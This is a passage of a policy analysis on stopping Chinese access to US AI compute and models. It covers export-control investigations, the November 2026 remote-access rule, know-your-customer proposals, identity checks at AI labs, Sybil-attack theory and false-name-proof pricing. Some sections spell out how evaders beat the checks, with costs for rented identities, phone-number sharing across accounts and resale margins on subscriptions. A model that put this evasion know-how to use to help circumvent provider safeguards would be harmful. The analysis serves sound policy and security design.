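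US officials had been looking into Megaspeed before it became widely known in late 2026, when news broke of a relationship between its former chief executive, Alice Huang, and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia. The Commerce and Justice Departments have since published a timeline, which Greenwood and Cameron (2026) summarize in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Investigators noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officials jointly checked the company that month, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), and the US side interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

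Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it repeatedly over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has also said that investigators "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. The US departments have promised to prosecute any criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

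A clean inspection would prove less than Megaspeed suggests. It would be good evidence that the chips were in place that day, unless the inspectors were looking at dummies like those in the Super Micro allegations, but it would not show who was using them. If the chips never left Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them, Megaspeed may have supplied those companies with the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them, without breaking US law at the time.

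Singapore and Malaysia are investigating narrower questions. Singapore opened its inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. It found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but barred her from re-entering the country for giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. Its other inquiries continue. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Malaysia is investigating whether anyone exported the AI hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary had brought into the country. Malaysia's findings should help show whether this is a case of diversion or renting.

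### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the law on renting computing power with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. It took effect on November 19, but the agency is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The rule keeps the headquarters test and adds the requirements in the table, where "Chinese customers" means all companies that the test covers.

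| Situation | Who needs a licence | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are going to a data center, in any country, that will give Chinese customers more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips and knows of that use | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| A data center starts supplying that much to Chinese customers after it has received its chips | The data center's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer | The same |
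| A data center was already supplying that much before the rule appeared | The data center, within 90 days (by February 17, 2027), if it wants to continue | The same |
| Chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the seller reports the transaction |

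BIS will decide applications for the data center licences case by case, so the rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies. The threshold counts indirect as well as direct access, which should cover a data center that rents to a middleman who rents to a Chinese developer. The rule also covers foreign-made equipment containing any controlled American chip, although export law often exempts products with only a small share of American content. Chip sellers and data centers are also expected to investigate who owns or controls their customers, a step toward the KYC duties that some advocates want for all cloud companies.

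Much depends on the meaning of "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. A data center that rents thousands of chips to a new company with no visible business would be taking a risk. But a data center that asks reasonable questions and gets convincing false answers may have broken no rule, so a good front company also protects its suppliers.

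The exception for recommender systems, which predict what a shopper will buy or a viewer will watch, raises a similar difficulty. The same chips can train a language model, so whether the exception applies depends on the customer's workload, which a data center may not be able to see. Some of China's largest AI developers also run shopping or social media businesses, so they have a legitimate reason to ask for the exception.

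The licence requirement for five more countries is aimed at front companies. Until November a seller could ship advanced chips to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent without asking BIS, and now BIS sees the transaction first. But front companies can operate in other countries. CNN reported that prosecutors in Taiwan had charged nine people over a scheme to move Nvidia chips to China through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong, and Japan is not among the five. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The exception for American companies could also be a weakness, since Janford was an American company on paper, although the new rule would at least require the seller to report a shipment to such a buyer.

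BIS has limited reach over a foreign data center that already owns its chips. The penalty it names for one that continues without a licence is "future export restrictions", which matters much more to a company that expects to buy new Nvidia chips every few years than to one that doesn't. BIS's claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal are also contestable, according to Morrison Foerster. If BIS acted on them, it would punish companies for a service that its 2009 and 2014 opinions appeared to permit.

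BIS has to interpret and enforce a rule that other parts of the government drafted. Its press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, and a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this before.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the main export control law so that BIS could regulate remote access directly, as it regulates shipments. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it still appears to be pending in the Senate. Meanwhile, BIS has attached the new duties to the chips, so a company needs a licence to move them, transfer them or put them to a different use. Wiley concludes that this narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it, so a Chinese company can still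 rent a smaller number of chips without anyone needing a licence. An interim rule is also easier to undo than a statute, and BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it.

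## The case for verifying each customer and its owners

The November rule holds a data center responsible for what it knew about its customers or deliberately avoided learning. Advocates of verification would replace that uncertain standard with a clear duty to establish who each customer is and who owns it. A provider would check before renting out large numbers of chips or opening a powerful model to a customer, and again while serving that customer.

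A provider that knows one actor holds many accounts can apply a single cap to all of them. Knowing the customer also makes a ban harder to evade, because the provider can refuse the same person if they try to sign up again. Verification lets a provider give a hacking tool to a hospital's security staff without giving it to anyone who claims to work there.

Advocates add that verification is manageable. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, so methods and paperwork already exist. Very few customers can afford enough chips to train a leading model, so a cloud company could check each one closely.

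### From banks to computing power

A 2021 executive order had told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, as a defence against hackers, and Microsoft had called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a scheme that applies these ideas to AI developers, and much of the later debate builds on it.

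They used the duties that American law places on banks as their model. A bank must identify each customer, assess the risk it poses and investigate the riskier ones further. It must also find the beneficial owners of companies, keep monitoring accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. A company that has been through these checks can give the same documents to a cloud provider.

Egan and Heim wanted full checks only above a threshold of total computing, which a cloud company can work out from the chip-hours it bills. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. The provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that crossed it without passing the checks.

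Few customers are likely to fall near a high threshold for computing use, since most either stay far below it or plan from the start to go far above it. Large customers need thousands of connected chips, so they usually reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. Providers therefore know about big orders before the work begins.

Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over export controls, since a cloud company can end a rental at any time but a government can't recall a chip once it has reached China. For that reason they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, preferring to identify renters and require a licence for above-threshold sales to companies on the Entity List.

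The claim that there are few large customers has weakened since 2023. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would be an 8- to 64-fold increase in three years. A threshold fixed at the level of GPT-4 would by now include many developers well behind the leaders. Egan and Heim foresaw this and wanted regular reviews, but each time the threshold rises, a customer who splits work across accounts can use more computing power in each account without reaching it.

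Their proposal also left out the computing that runs finished models, so it didn't cover most of the traffic in the account campaigns. It also wouldn't show a provider what its customers do with the chips. Training a model and serving one can both take a lot of computing, and some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that they can't see the customer's data. Egan and Heim hoped that the number of chips, and the way a customer wants them connected, would roughly indicate their use.

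The banking precedent is also less encouraging than it looks. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion. Customers split their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Compliance with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim cite this history as a lesson in how to design such rules, and it supports them on one point, that cloud companies would probably not check customers carefully until a regulator had fined one.

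### What a check would involve

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies reproduces the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The proposal had no size threshold and covered every foreign customer of every American company that rents out basic computing resources, including customers on free trials, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice explaining the proposal, justifies it on the grounds that hackers quickly replace the servers they have used and that foreign resellers may not record who their customers are.

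The provider would first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". If they were, it would have nothing more to do. The term includes any company organized under American law and anyone located in the United States, so a front company in Florida with a Florida resident as its named owner would face no further checks. The proposal did require "reasonable due diligence" on claims of U.S. status, so it would depend heavily on the check that providers would have most reason to rush.

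From a foreign customer the provider would collect:

- its name and address, and for a company also the country of incorporation and the names of the beneficial owners
- the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet address, date and time of each access to the account.

A name and address would identify an honest customer, but the payment source and access records would be more useful for detecting a dishonest one, because two accounts under different names may share a card or a network.

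The provider would then verify the information before opening the account, using documents, other methods such as checks against independent records, or both. It would have to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. This is a standard of effort, as in banking, so a provider deceived by a good forgery could still have complied.

Checking the owners is harder. The proposal counted anyone who held at least 25 percent of a company, or exercised substantial control over it, as a beneficial owner, a definition Egan and Heim had also borrowed from Treasury rules. If five partners hold 20 percent each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider has to work out who is in control. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, which adds together the stakes of restricted owners, this test applies to each holder separately. The provider also has to find the real owner, which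 is difficult when a stranger has agreed to appear on the paperwork.

Providers could adapt the verification procedure to the risk. If the ordinary methods failed or left doubts about a company, the provider would have to learn more about the people behind it, including whoever signed for the account. Meanwhile, it could give the customer access with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. It also needed written rules for refusing and closing accounts, and a way for wrongly rejected customers to seek redress.

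After an account opened, the customer would have to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically verify its customer information again. Each year the provider would certify its program to the Commerce Department and state how often it had failed to verify someone. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed, so that investigators could request them.

An American provider would also have to make sure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification program, send the Department details of that program every year, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a failing. This would work for resellers that buy openly, but a transfer station poses as an ordinary customer, so the provider would have to discover the resale before the duty had any effect.

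These steps don't limit how many accounts a verified customer may hold, so a customer who passed the check ten times could have ten verified accounts. The Department wanted records that investigators could follow. To enforce a limit per customer, a provider would also have to compare each new customer with its existing ones and add up the use of those that match. Egan and Heim gave providers that job, reasonably noting that they already try to catch customers who pose as several to get around their terms of service.

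The Commerce Department never finalised the rule, and AGORA still lists it as proposed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, one of the two behind the rule. That order was the basis for the reseller duties and for a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Trump had issued the other order, on identity checks, in 2021.

### Customer checks as a condition of a chip licence

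The government has since required know-your-customer (KYC) checks in a narrower setting. Under the January 2026 policy that lets Chinese companies buy chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, the exporter must send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a description of the buyer's KYC procedures. BIS says these must prevent remote access by military users and companies on the Entity List, among others. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also list any intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, one of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application.

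This gives officials a list of users before the chips leave the United States, which the 2024 proposal would not have done. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) treats the conditions as a sign of what the government may expect of future exports.

The weak point is that a Chinese cloud company would be screening Chinese customers for links to the Chinese military, and it would lose business each time it found one. The exporter certifies the result but has to rely on the buyer for most of the facts. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, and the value of the conditions depends on whether it does. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, an American cloud company would do the checking and could cut off a customer who lied.

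### Identity checks by AI companies

AI companies have gone further than the law requires. In 2025, for example, Anthropic banned majority-owned affiliates of companies from unsupported regions. It argued that China can legally compel its companies to share data or help its intelligence services, so basing a subsidiary abroad offers little protection. It also feared that such subsidiaries would use Claude to develop rival models.

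In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity at this level. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need the physical document and a phone with a camera, and may try several times. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the images.

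By August, Anthropic had added checks on businesses. An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it goes through the ID check. This shows that the company exists and that a real person represents it. But Anthropic's published list of this information doesn't include the company's owners, so to enforce its ownership ban, Anthropic would have to identify them from another source, such as a company register. Where registers don't name owners, a registration number is little help in identifying who is behind the company.

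These checks reach only some users. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as saying in June that the new policy would affect a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, giving them a way to appeal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that access from an unsupported region can also trigger a check. An account that attracts no attention may never face one. Qian said in May that she could still use Claude from mainland China without being checked.

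The Alibaba campaigns that Anthropic has described began after the April rollout, so selective checks did not prevent them. Advocates of verification can fairly answer that this is weak evidence about checks on every account. But the compute proposal was practical because its customers were said to be few, whereas Claude has a huge number of individual users.

Verified tiers avoid some of that difficulty, because the customer has a reason to ask for the check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains why the company began checking identity for security work. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone who plans to attack it, and a filter that reads only the request must either refuse both or help both.

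By May the program had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. A user with ordinary access who asked for a working demonstration of the flaw got a refusal or a harmless substitute. A verified defender got the demonstration but no help running it against a live system. Only the most trusted group, using GPT-5.5-Cyber, got that help. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less often and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the top level mostly controlled what users were permitted to do. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes the version of Astra released in November as built to keep such research within its authorized scope.

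OpenAI combines the identity check with account security. From June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on protections against stolen logins, while organizations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems resist phishing. Verification does little good if a verified account can be stolen or sold. The security rule helps against theft but doesn't stop a customer from selling access, which OpenAI addresses through its ban on resale and its monitoring.

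Anthropic's restricted releases apply the idea more strictly. The company admitted so few organizations to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, that it could know each of them, and one actor posing as many would have gained very little. But many legitimate defenders don't get access. OpenAI's tiers reach more of them, though OpenAI has to judge many more applicants, and any approval could be a mistake.

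### Forged and rented identities

The most common objection is that determined evaders will pass the checks. ITIF, a Washington think tank, supported the aim of the cloud proposal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier notice thought hackers were too savvy for identity checks to stop. Forgery tools have improved since then. Qian reports that AI services can now produce fake documents and moving digital copies of a face good enough to pass remote checks. Evaders whose forgeries fail can still turn to brokers who recruit real people.

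Advocates reply that even an imperfect check is useful because it makes each extra identity cost money. In one example from Qian, traders sold iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 to supply fake users of Worldcoin, a project that registers people by their eyes. Passing a live check with a passport probably costs more. But even at $30, an identity costs six times the $5 credit on a new API account, so bulk registration for the credit would lose money.

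At the same price of $30 each, 20,000 identities would cost $600,000, a small sum for a developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model. An operator who shares a $200 subscription among many customers could also recover $30 quickly. Anthropic could probably end most abuse of free offers by checking every account, but the labs it has accused would pay for new identities and continue, at least until Anthropic made them replace identities much faster.

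The case for verification is stronger for computing power. Paying someone else to pass a face check isn't enough to order $50 million of chip time. The buyer has to be a company with a payment record, a plausible purpose and people who can answer a sales team's questions, and each of these can expose a front company. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who had allegedly exported AI chips to China through ALX Solutions, a California company. Morrison Foerster notes that they formed it 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips, that it received about $1 million from a company in China, and that it had failed a BIS check in Singapore. The company's age alone would have led a careful supplier to ask questions. Some front companies are better prepared. Egan and Heim proposed that government investigators also make spot checks on large customers, which is practical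 only while there are few of them.

Rented identities also hurt the people who rent them out. Qian points out that someone who buys a face to open an AI account can reuse it to open a fraudulent bank account or make fake videos. The person in the picture, often in a poor country, then faces the legal trouble. Stricter checks could make this worse, because if a provider allowed only one account per face, as a limit per person requires, a pool of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people.

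Bank fraud created this trade and would sustain it without AI, but that doesn't excuse adding to the demand. It would be better to check fewer individuals. Limiting checks to companies that rent very large amounts of computing creates almost no demand for faces. Neither does limiting them to professional security tools, where applicants need an employer and a work history as well as a passport. The objection is strongest against checking every chatbot user, because many people would be recruited and each account gives the least valuable access.

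### Stored documents and people who cannot pass

Every provider that checks identities also creates a store of personal data worth stealing. Constantin (2026) raised this concern in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* in June, when Anthropic announced that it might collect a template of a user's facial geometry as well as the ID and selfie. People can replace a stolen password but not their face. SC Media reported that users had already criticized the identity-verification company Persona for its data retention and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic.

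Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the images and may use them only for verification and fraud prevention, and that Anthropic never trains models on them. Anthropic sets the retention period but doesn't state it on its help page. The first version of that page allowed Persona to use the data "to improve their ability to prevent fraud", while the August version refers to several unnamed "fraud prevention partners". Because Persona stores the images, a thief who broke into Anthropic's systems wouldn't find them there, but documents from Persona's many clients are also gathered in one place.

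The risk would fall if providers kept less data. The 2024 proposal would have accepted a description of the document in place of a copy, so a provider could record that it had seen a valid passport and delete the picture. But without an image or face template, a provider can't easily tell whether the same face has already been used to open another account. Personhood credentials are meant to avoid this tradeoff by letting people prove that they are distinct individuals without revealing who they are.

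Other people lose access because they can't pass. Anthropic refuses expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs, which excludes some people whose identity is not in doubt. Users who run out of attempts can contact the company, but the page lists no alternative to a physical photo ID. The Commerce Department's proposal was more flexible because it allowed verification without documents. Anthropic could do the same for ordinary accounts, or give people who can't pass a low usage limit instead of no access. A low limit without verification would again reward people for opening extra accounts, though less so, which makes the size of the limit very important.

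Identity checks may also exclude customers because of their nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber who said they lived in New Zealand, lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. EconoTimes found that only some users who had verified with Chinese passports lost their accounts.

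Anthropic's published rules depend on where a user is and who controls a company, but a passport doesn't prove either. Someone who left Russia ten years ago has the same passport as someone who still lives there. The remedy is to ask for evidence of residence too, as the 2024 proposal would have done by collecting addresses and places of use. Until Anthropic explains the suspensions, outsiders can't tell whether its checks enforce its published rules or a stricter, unpublished rule.

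### Small providers

The four companies that dominate the American cloud market could absorb the cost of checks, but many others could not easily do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because officials didn't know how many companies resell cloud services or how many already checked their customers. Even the upper figure is less than half a percent of what American financial institutions spent on financial crime compliance in 2022.

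The burden on a company depends on how many customers it has. The Bureau estimated that identifying and verifying a customer and recording the result would take 20 minutes. A small provider that gains 1,000 foreign customers a year would spend about 330 hours on these checks, or eight weeks of one employee's time, not counting any annual certification. If a customer rents a server for a few dollars a month, the check could cost more than the provider earns from that customer.

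The Commerce Department refused to exempt small companies, because hackers would have moved to them. But a reseller could adopt its supplier's identification program, and a provider that ran a good program against abuse could apply for an exemption. Joining a consortium for sharing and analysing data would count in the provider's favour.

Egan and Heim's threshold would barely affect small providers, since few could supply that much computing. They were more worried about cloud companies abroad. If only American providers ran checks, customers who valued privacy or had something to hide could rent elsewhere, and over time the United States would lose business and know less about who was training large models. They hoped other governments would join the scheme, and saw threatening to withhold American chips as a last resort.

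## The case for making extra identities worthless

Identity checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and a broker who recruits enough willing strangers can still get past them. An older line of work in economics and computer science instead looks for rules that let people open as many accounts as they like but gain nothing from the extra ones. If ten accounts together got exactly what one account gets for the same money, nobody would need to check which accounts belong to the same person, and customers could stay anonymous.

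### Why strangers can't prove they are different people

Making extra identities worthless appeals most to people who doubt that a provider can ever tell two customers from one customer posing as two. Douceur gave that doubt a formal basis by modelling computers that know each other only through messages, with no authority to vouch for anyone. He assumed, in the defenders' favour, that every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. In the model, honest participants present one identity each, and attackers present as many as they can.

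In this setting, two strangers can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one machine needs for one. Because such a test measures resources, an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and create an unlimited number of false identities.

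Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs only ten vouchers, an attacker who controls ten accepted identities can admit any number of others. If members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with one ordinary machine can get 100 identities into a system with 1,000 honest members, by presenting a different identity to each group of ten.

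Douceur concluded that identities are reliable without a central authority only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests identities at the same moment, and more participants vouch for each identity than there are cheats. He called these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

An AI company is a central authority over its own accounts, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But the company doesn't know who is a distinct person, and has to rely on governments that issue passports or phone companies that issue numbers. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for an authority to ensure that each person holds only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

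### What it costs to distrust newcomers

A system that can't tell strangers apart can still treat all of them with caution. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the resulting loss. They modelled an online community whose members are paired at random over many rounds. If both partners cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the record attached to any name, and in each round a few members leave and newcomers replace them.

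When names are permanent, members can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing whoever cheated in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives only if established members often exploit newcomers, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues, so that a member loses more by starting again under a new name than they gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement does substantially better. If a fraction α of the members leaves in each round, the dues reduce the total payoff by α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, which is a little over 5 percent when one member in ten leaves.

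Honest newcomers bear most of this burden. Anthropic's Evaluation tier, where new customers start with low limits, is a form of dues. A developer with a real product to launch has to wait because other new customers may be returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick considered slow starts less efficient than dues that pass from newcomers to established members, because nobody gains what the newcomer loses in a slow start. A provider that is short of chips wastes a little less, since it can use the capacity that newcomers don't get to serve other customers.

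### Why only a proportional rule resists both splitting and merging

Suppose that a user with payment or other resources r receives f(r). A user who divides r into x and y and opens two accounts receives f(x) + f(y). Splitting therefore never pays if, for every x and y,

f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y).

Users can also pool their money behind one account, which gains them nothing if f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y). A rule that rewards neither splitting nor pooling must satisfy both conditions, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Two dollars must then buy twice as much as one dollar, and half a dollar half as much. As long as paying more never gets a user less, the only function with this property is f(r) = kr, a fixed quantity k for every dollar.

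Free tiers violate the first condition. When x and y are zero, it becomes f(0) ≥ 2f(0), which is false for any positive f(0), so a provider that gives something to an account that pays nothing rewards a second account as well. Equal shares fail because two accounts get two shares, just as extra applications got extra chances in the H-1B visa lottery. A discount on the first tokens of each month fails because a customer with two accounts gets it twice, and a hard cap fails because a customer can buy twice the cap through two accounts. All these rules need an identity check, or some other cost per account that is larger than the gain.

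*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves a related result for Bitcoin, where "miners" contribute computing power and compete for a fixed reward. Paying miners in proportion to their computing power is the only rule that treats them all alike, never charges them, hands out the whole reward and gives no advantage to splitting into several accounts or pooling with other miners. Suppose two miners each have 2 units of computing power. If rewards are proportional to the square of computing power, a miner expects half the reward as one account but only a third as two accounts of 1 unit, so two separate miners with 1 unit each would gain by merging. If rewards are proportional to the square root, splitting raises the miner's share from 50 to about 59 percent.

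The proof assumes that miners care only about their average income. If they dislike risk and each reward goes to one random winner, no rule meets all the conditions, because pooling makes income steadier. Dividing each reward exactly in proportion solves this. A metered bill already works that way, but a lottery for scarce access to a model would not.

Pay-as-you-go token prices are proportional to use, but many of the other terms that AI companies offer are not. Anthropic's limits on each organization favour splitting one account into several, while volume discounts favour merging accounts. In April 2026, Zafar's *STOP — Claim Your Free Claude Credits Before April 17 (New Usage Bundles)* listed bundles that sold $50 of Claude use for $45 and $1,000 of use for $700. Twenty people who each wanted the $50 bundle would save $200 in total by buying the $1,000 bundle together. A one-time credit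 from the same month was closer to proportional. According to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, subscribers to the $20, $100 and $200 individual plans each got a credit equal to the price of the plan, so five $20 subscriptions earned the same credit as one $100 subscription.

A flat subscription is an extreme case of a rule that rewards people for merging into one account. Ten people who can each pay only $20 get nothing from a $200 plan separately, but a very large allowance if they share one. A provider can therefore remove every advantage of extra accounts and still leave people a strong reason to resell access.

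### False-name-proof rules and what they give up

Designers of auctions and voting rules face a harder version of the problem, because their participants also choose what to report about themselves. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews rules that are false-name-proof, meaning that no participant ever benefits from using more than one identifier.

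A voting rule with this property can make very little use of people's votes. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule picks an option if every vote supports it and otherwise flips a coin, so an option that leads by a hundred votes to one wins only half the time. With more than two, the best rule picks two options at random and applies the same procedure to them.

A bidder can profit from using extra identities in some auctions. Suppose a seller offers two items, and one bidder values the pair at $100 while another values it at $80. Neither wants just one item. In the standard auction for such cases, each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won, so the first bidder gets the pair for $80. But the second bidder can enter under two names and have each bid $80 for a different item. Together, these bids beat the $100 offer. Each name pays only $20, because $20 plus the other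 name's $80 would have been enough to win. The second bidder gets the pair for $40, even though the first bidder values it more.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give them to the people who value them most. The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one lot to one bidder, even when two customers would make better use of the parts. An auction can do both if each extra item is worth less to a bidder than the one before. Chips for training a large model often don't meet that condition, since a developer who needs 1,000 connected chips may have little use for 500. A cloud company that auctioned blocks of chips would have to choose between making false names useless and always giving the chips to the customers who value them most.

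Conitzer and Yokoo also describe ways to recover some of what is lost under these rules. One relies on false names costing something. If an extra vote raises a side's chance of winning by only one percentage point, nobody will pay more for another name than a hundredth of what winning is worth to them.

Another approach is to verify only some participants. Suppose option A is leading option B in a majority vote. The organizer asks for identification from as many A voters as there are B voters, plus one. If any don't answer, the organizer drops them and starts again. More generally, whenever one person might profit from running a group of identities, the organizer has to question at least two of them, because one person can answer for only one.

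An AI company could use this method to question the holders of a few accounts from each suspicious group instead of checking every customer. It would work against a person acting alone, but an operator who pays brokers for real people can have a second person answer.

### When an extra account pays

Providers are unlikely to make every offer proportional, because free trials and flat plans attract customers. When an offer isn't proportional, an operator keeps adding accounts while the value of one more exceeds the cost of opening and keeping it. A provider can therefore discourage extra accounts by raising that cost or lowering that value.

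Requiring a phone number can add less than the price of a number to the cost of each account. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that one number can often serve several accounts. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account also has a cost e that an operator can't share between accounts, an account costs K/m + e instead of K + e. Anthropic had a phone requirement in 2024, when it asked for a verified number for its $5 credit and did not accept internet phone numbers or landlines. NeuronFeed's *$5 in free Claude API credits on signup*, a listing on a deals site, still mentioned phone verification in 2026.

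They applied this formula to prices other researchers had recorded for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A service that supplied one verification code per account charged 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and the costs an operator could not share across accounts came to about half a cent per account. Using each SIM card for five accounts cut the cost per account from 14.6 cents to between 3.4 and 9 cents, so a defender who assumed one number per account would have overstated the cost 1.6 to 4.3 times. The cheapest accounts sold for 8.5 cents, which is consistent with sharing but doesn't prove it.

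The choice of remedy matters as much as the estimate. Raising the price of verification codes by a cent would have cost an honest user a cent and the operator nothing, because the operator wasn't buying codes. With SIM cards at 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number would have raised the cost of 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, and a user with one account would have paid nothing extra. The calculation leaves out families and small firms that keep several accounts on one number, who would bear some of the cost.

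Subscriptions offer far more value per account than the free credit. According to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly cap. It then priced the tokens at API rates. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the $200 plans provided up to $14,000 worth of tokens a month for ChatGPT Pro and up to $8,000 for Claude Max. These are list prices, not what the tokens cost the companies to produce. The table applies the cost test to the two Anthropic offers, using the usual Chinese resale price of about 14 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens.

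| | New-account credit | Claude Max at full use, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to Anthropic | $0 | $200 |
| Tokens at API prices | $5 | up to $8,000 |
| Income from reselling them | $0.70 | up to $1,120 |
| Account cost above which resale loses money | $0.70 | up to $920 |

If Anthropic added about a dollar to the cost of each account, it could stop resellers from opening many accounts to collect the $5 credit. Someone who would otherwise buy the tokens at full price might still open a second account, because the credit is worth the full $5 to them, but Anthropic would lose little on each such person.

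No ordinary identity check would do the same for the subscription. A week's share of the full allowance would bring a reseller about $260, enough to cover the $200 plan and a $30 rented identity even if Anthropic banned the account on the eighth day. A reseller would lose money only if the plan provided less than about $1,430 of tokens, under a fifth of the measured maximum. An allowance that small would also restrict the heaviest honest users. Resellers earn less than the table suggests, since they can't always sell the whole allowance.

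Anthropic has tried, with some hesitation, to reduce the advantage of flat plans. In April Zafar reported that outside tools such as OpenClaw would draw on metered "extra usage" instead of the subscription. By June the company had paused a related change, and use through outside apps still counted against subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. In October it added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Credits with a fixed dollar value are easier to control than a loosely defined allowance, but Anthropic offered them in addition to that allowance, not as a replacement.

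### Deposits, puzzles and stakes

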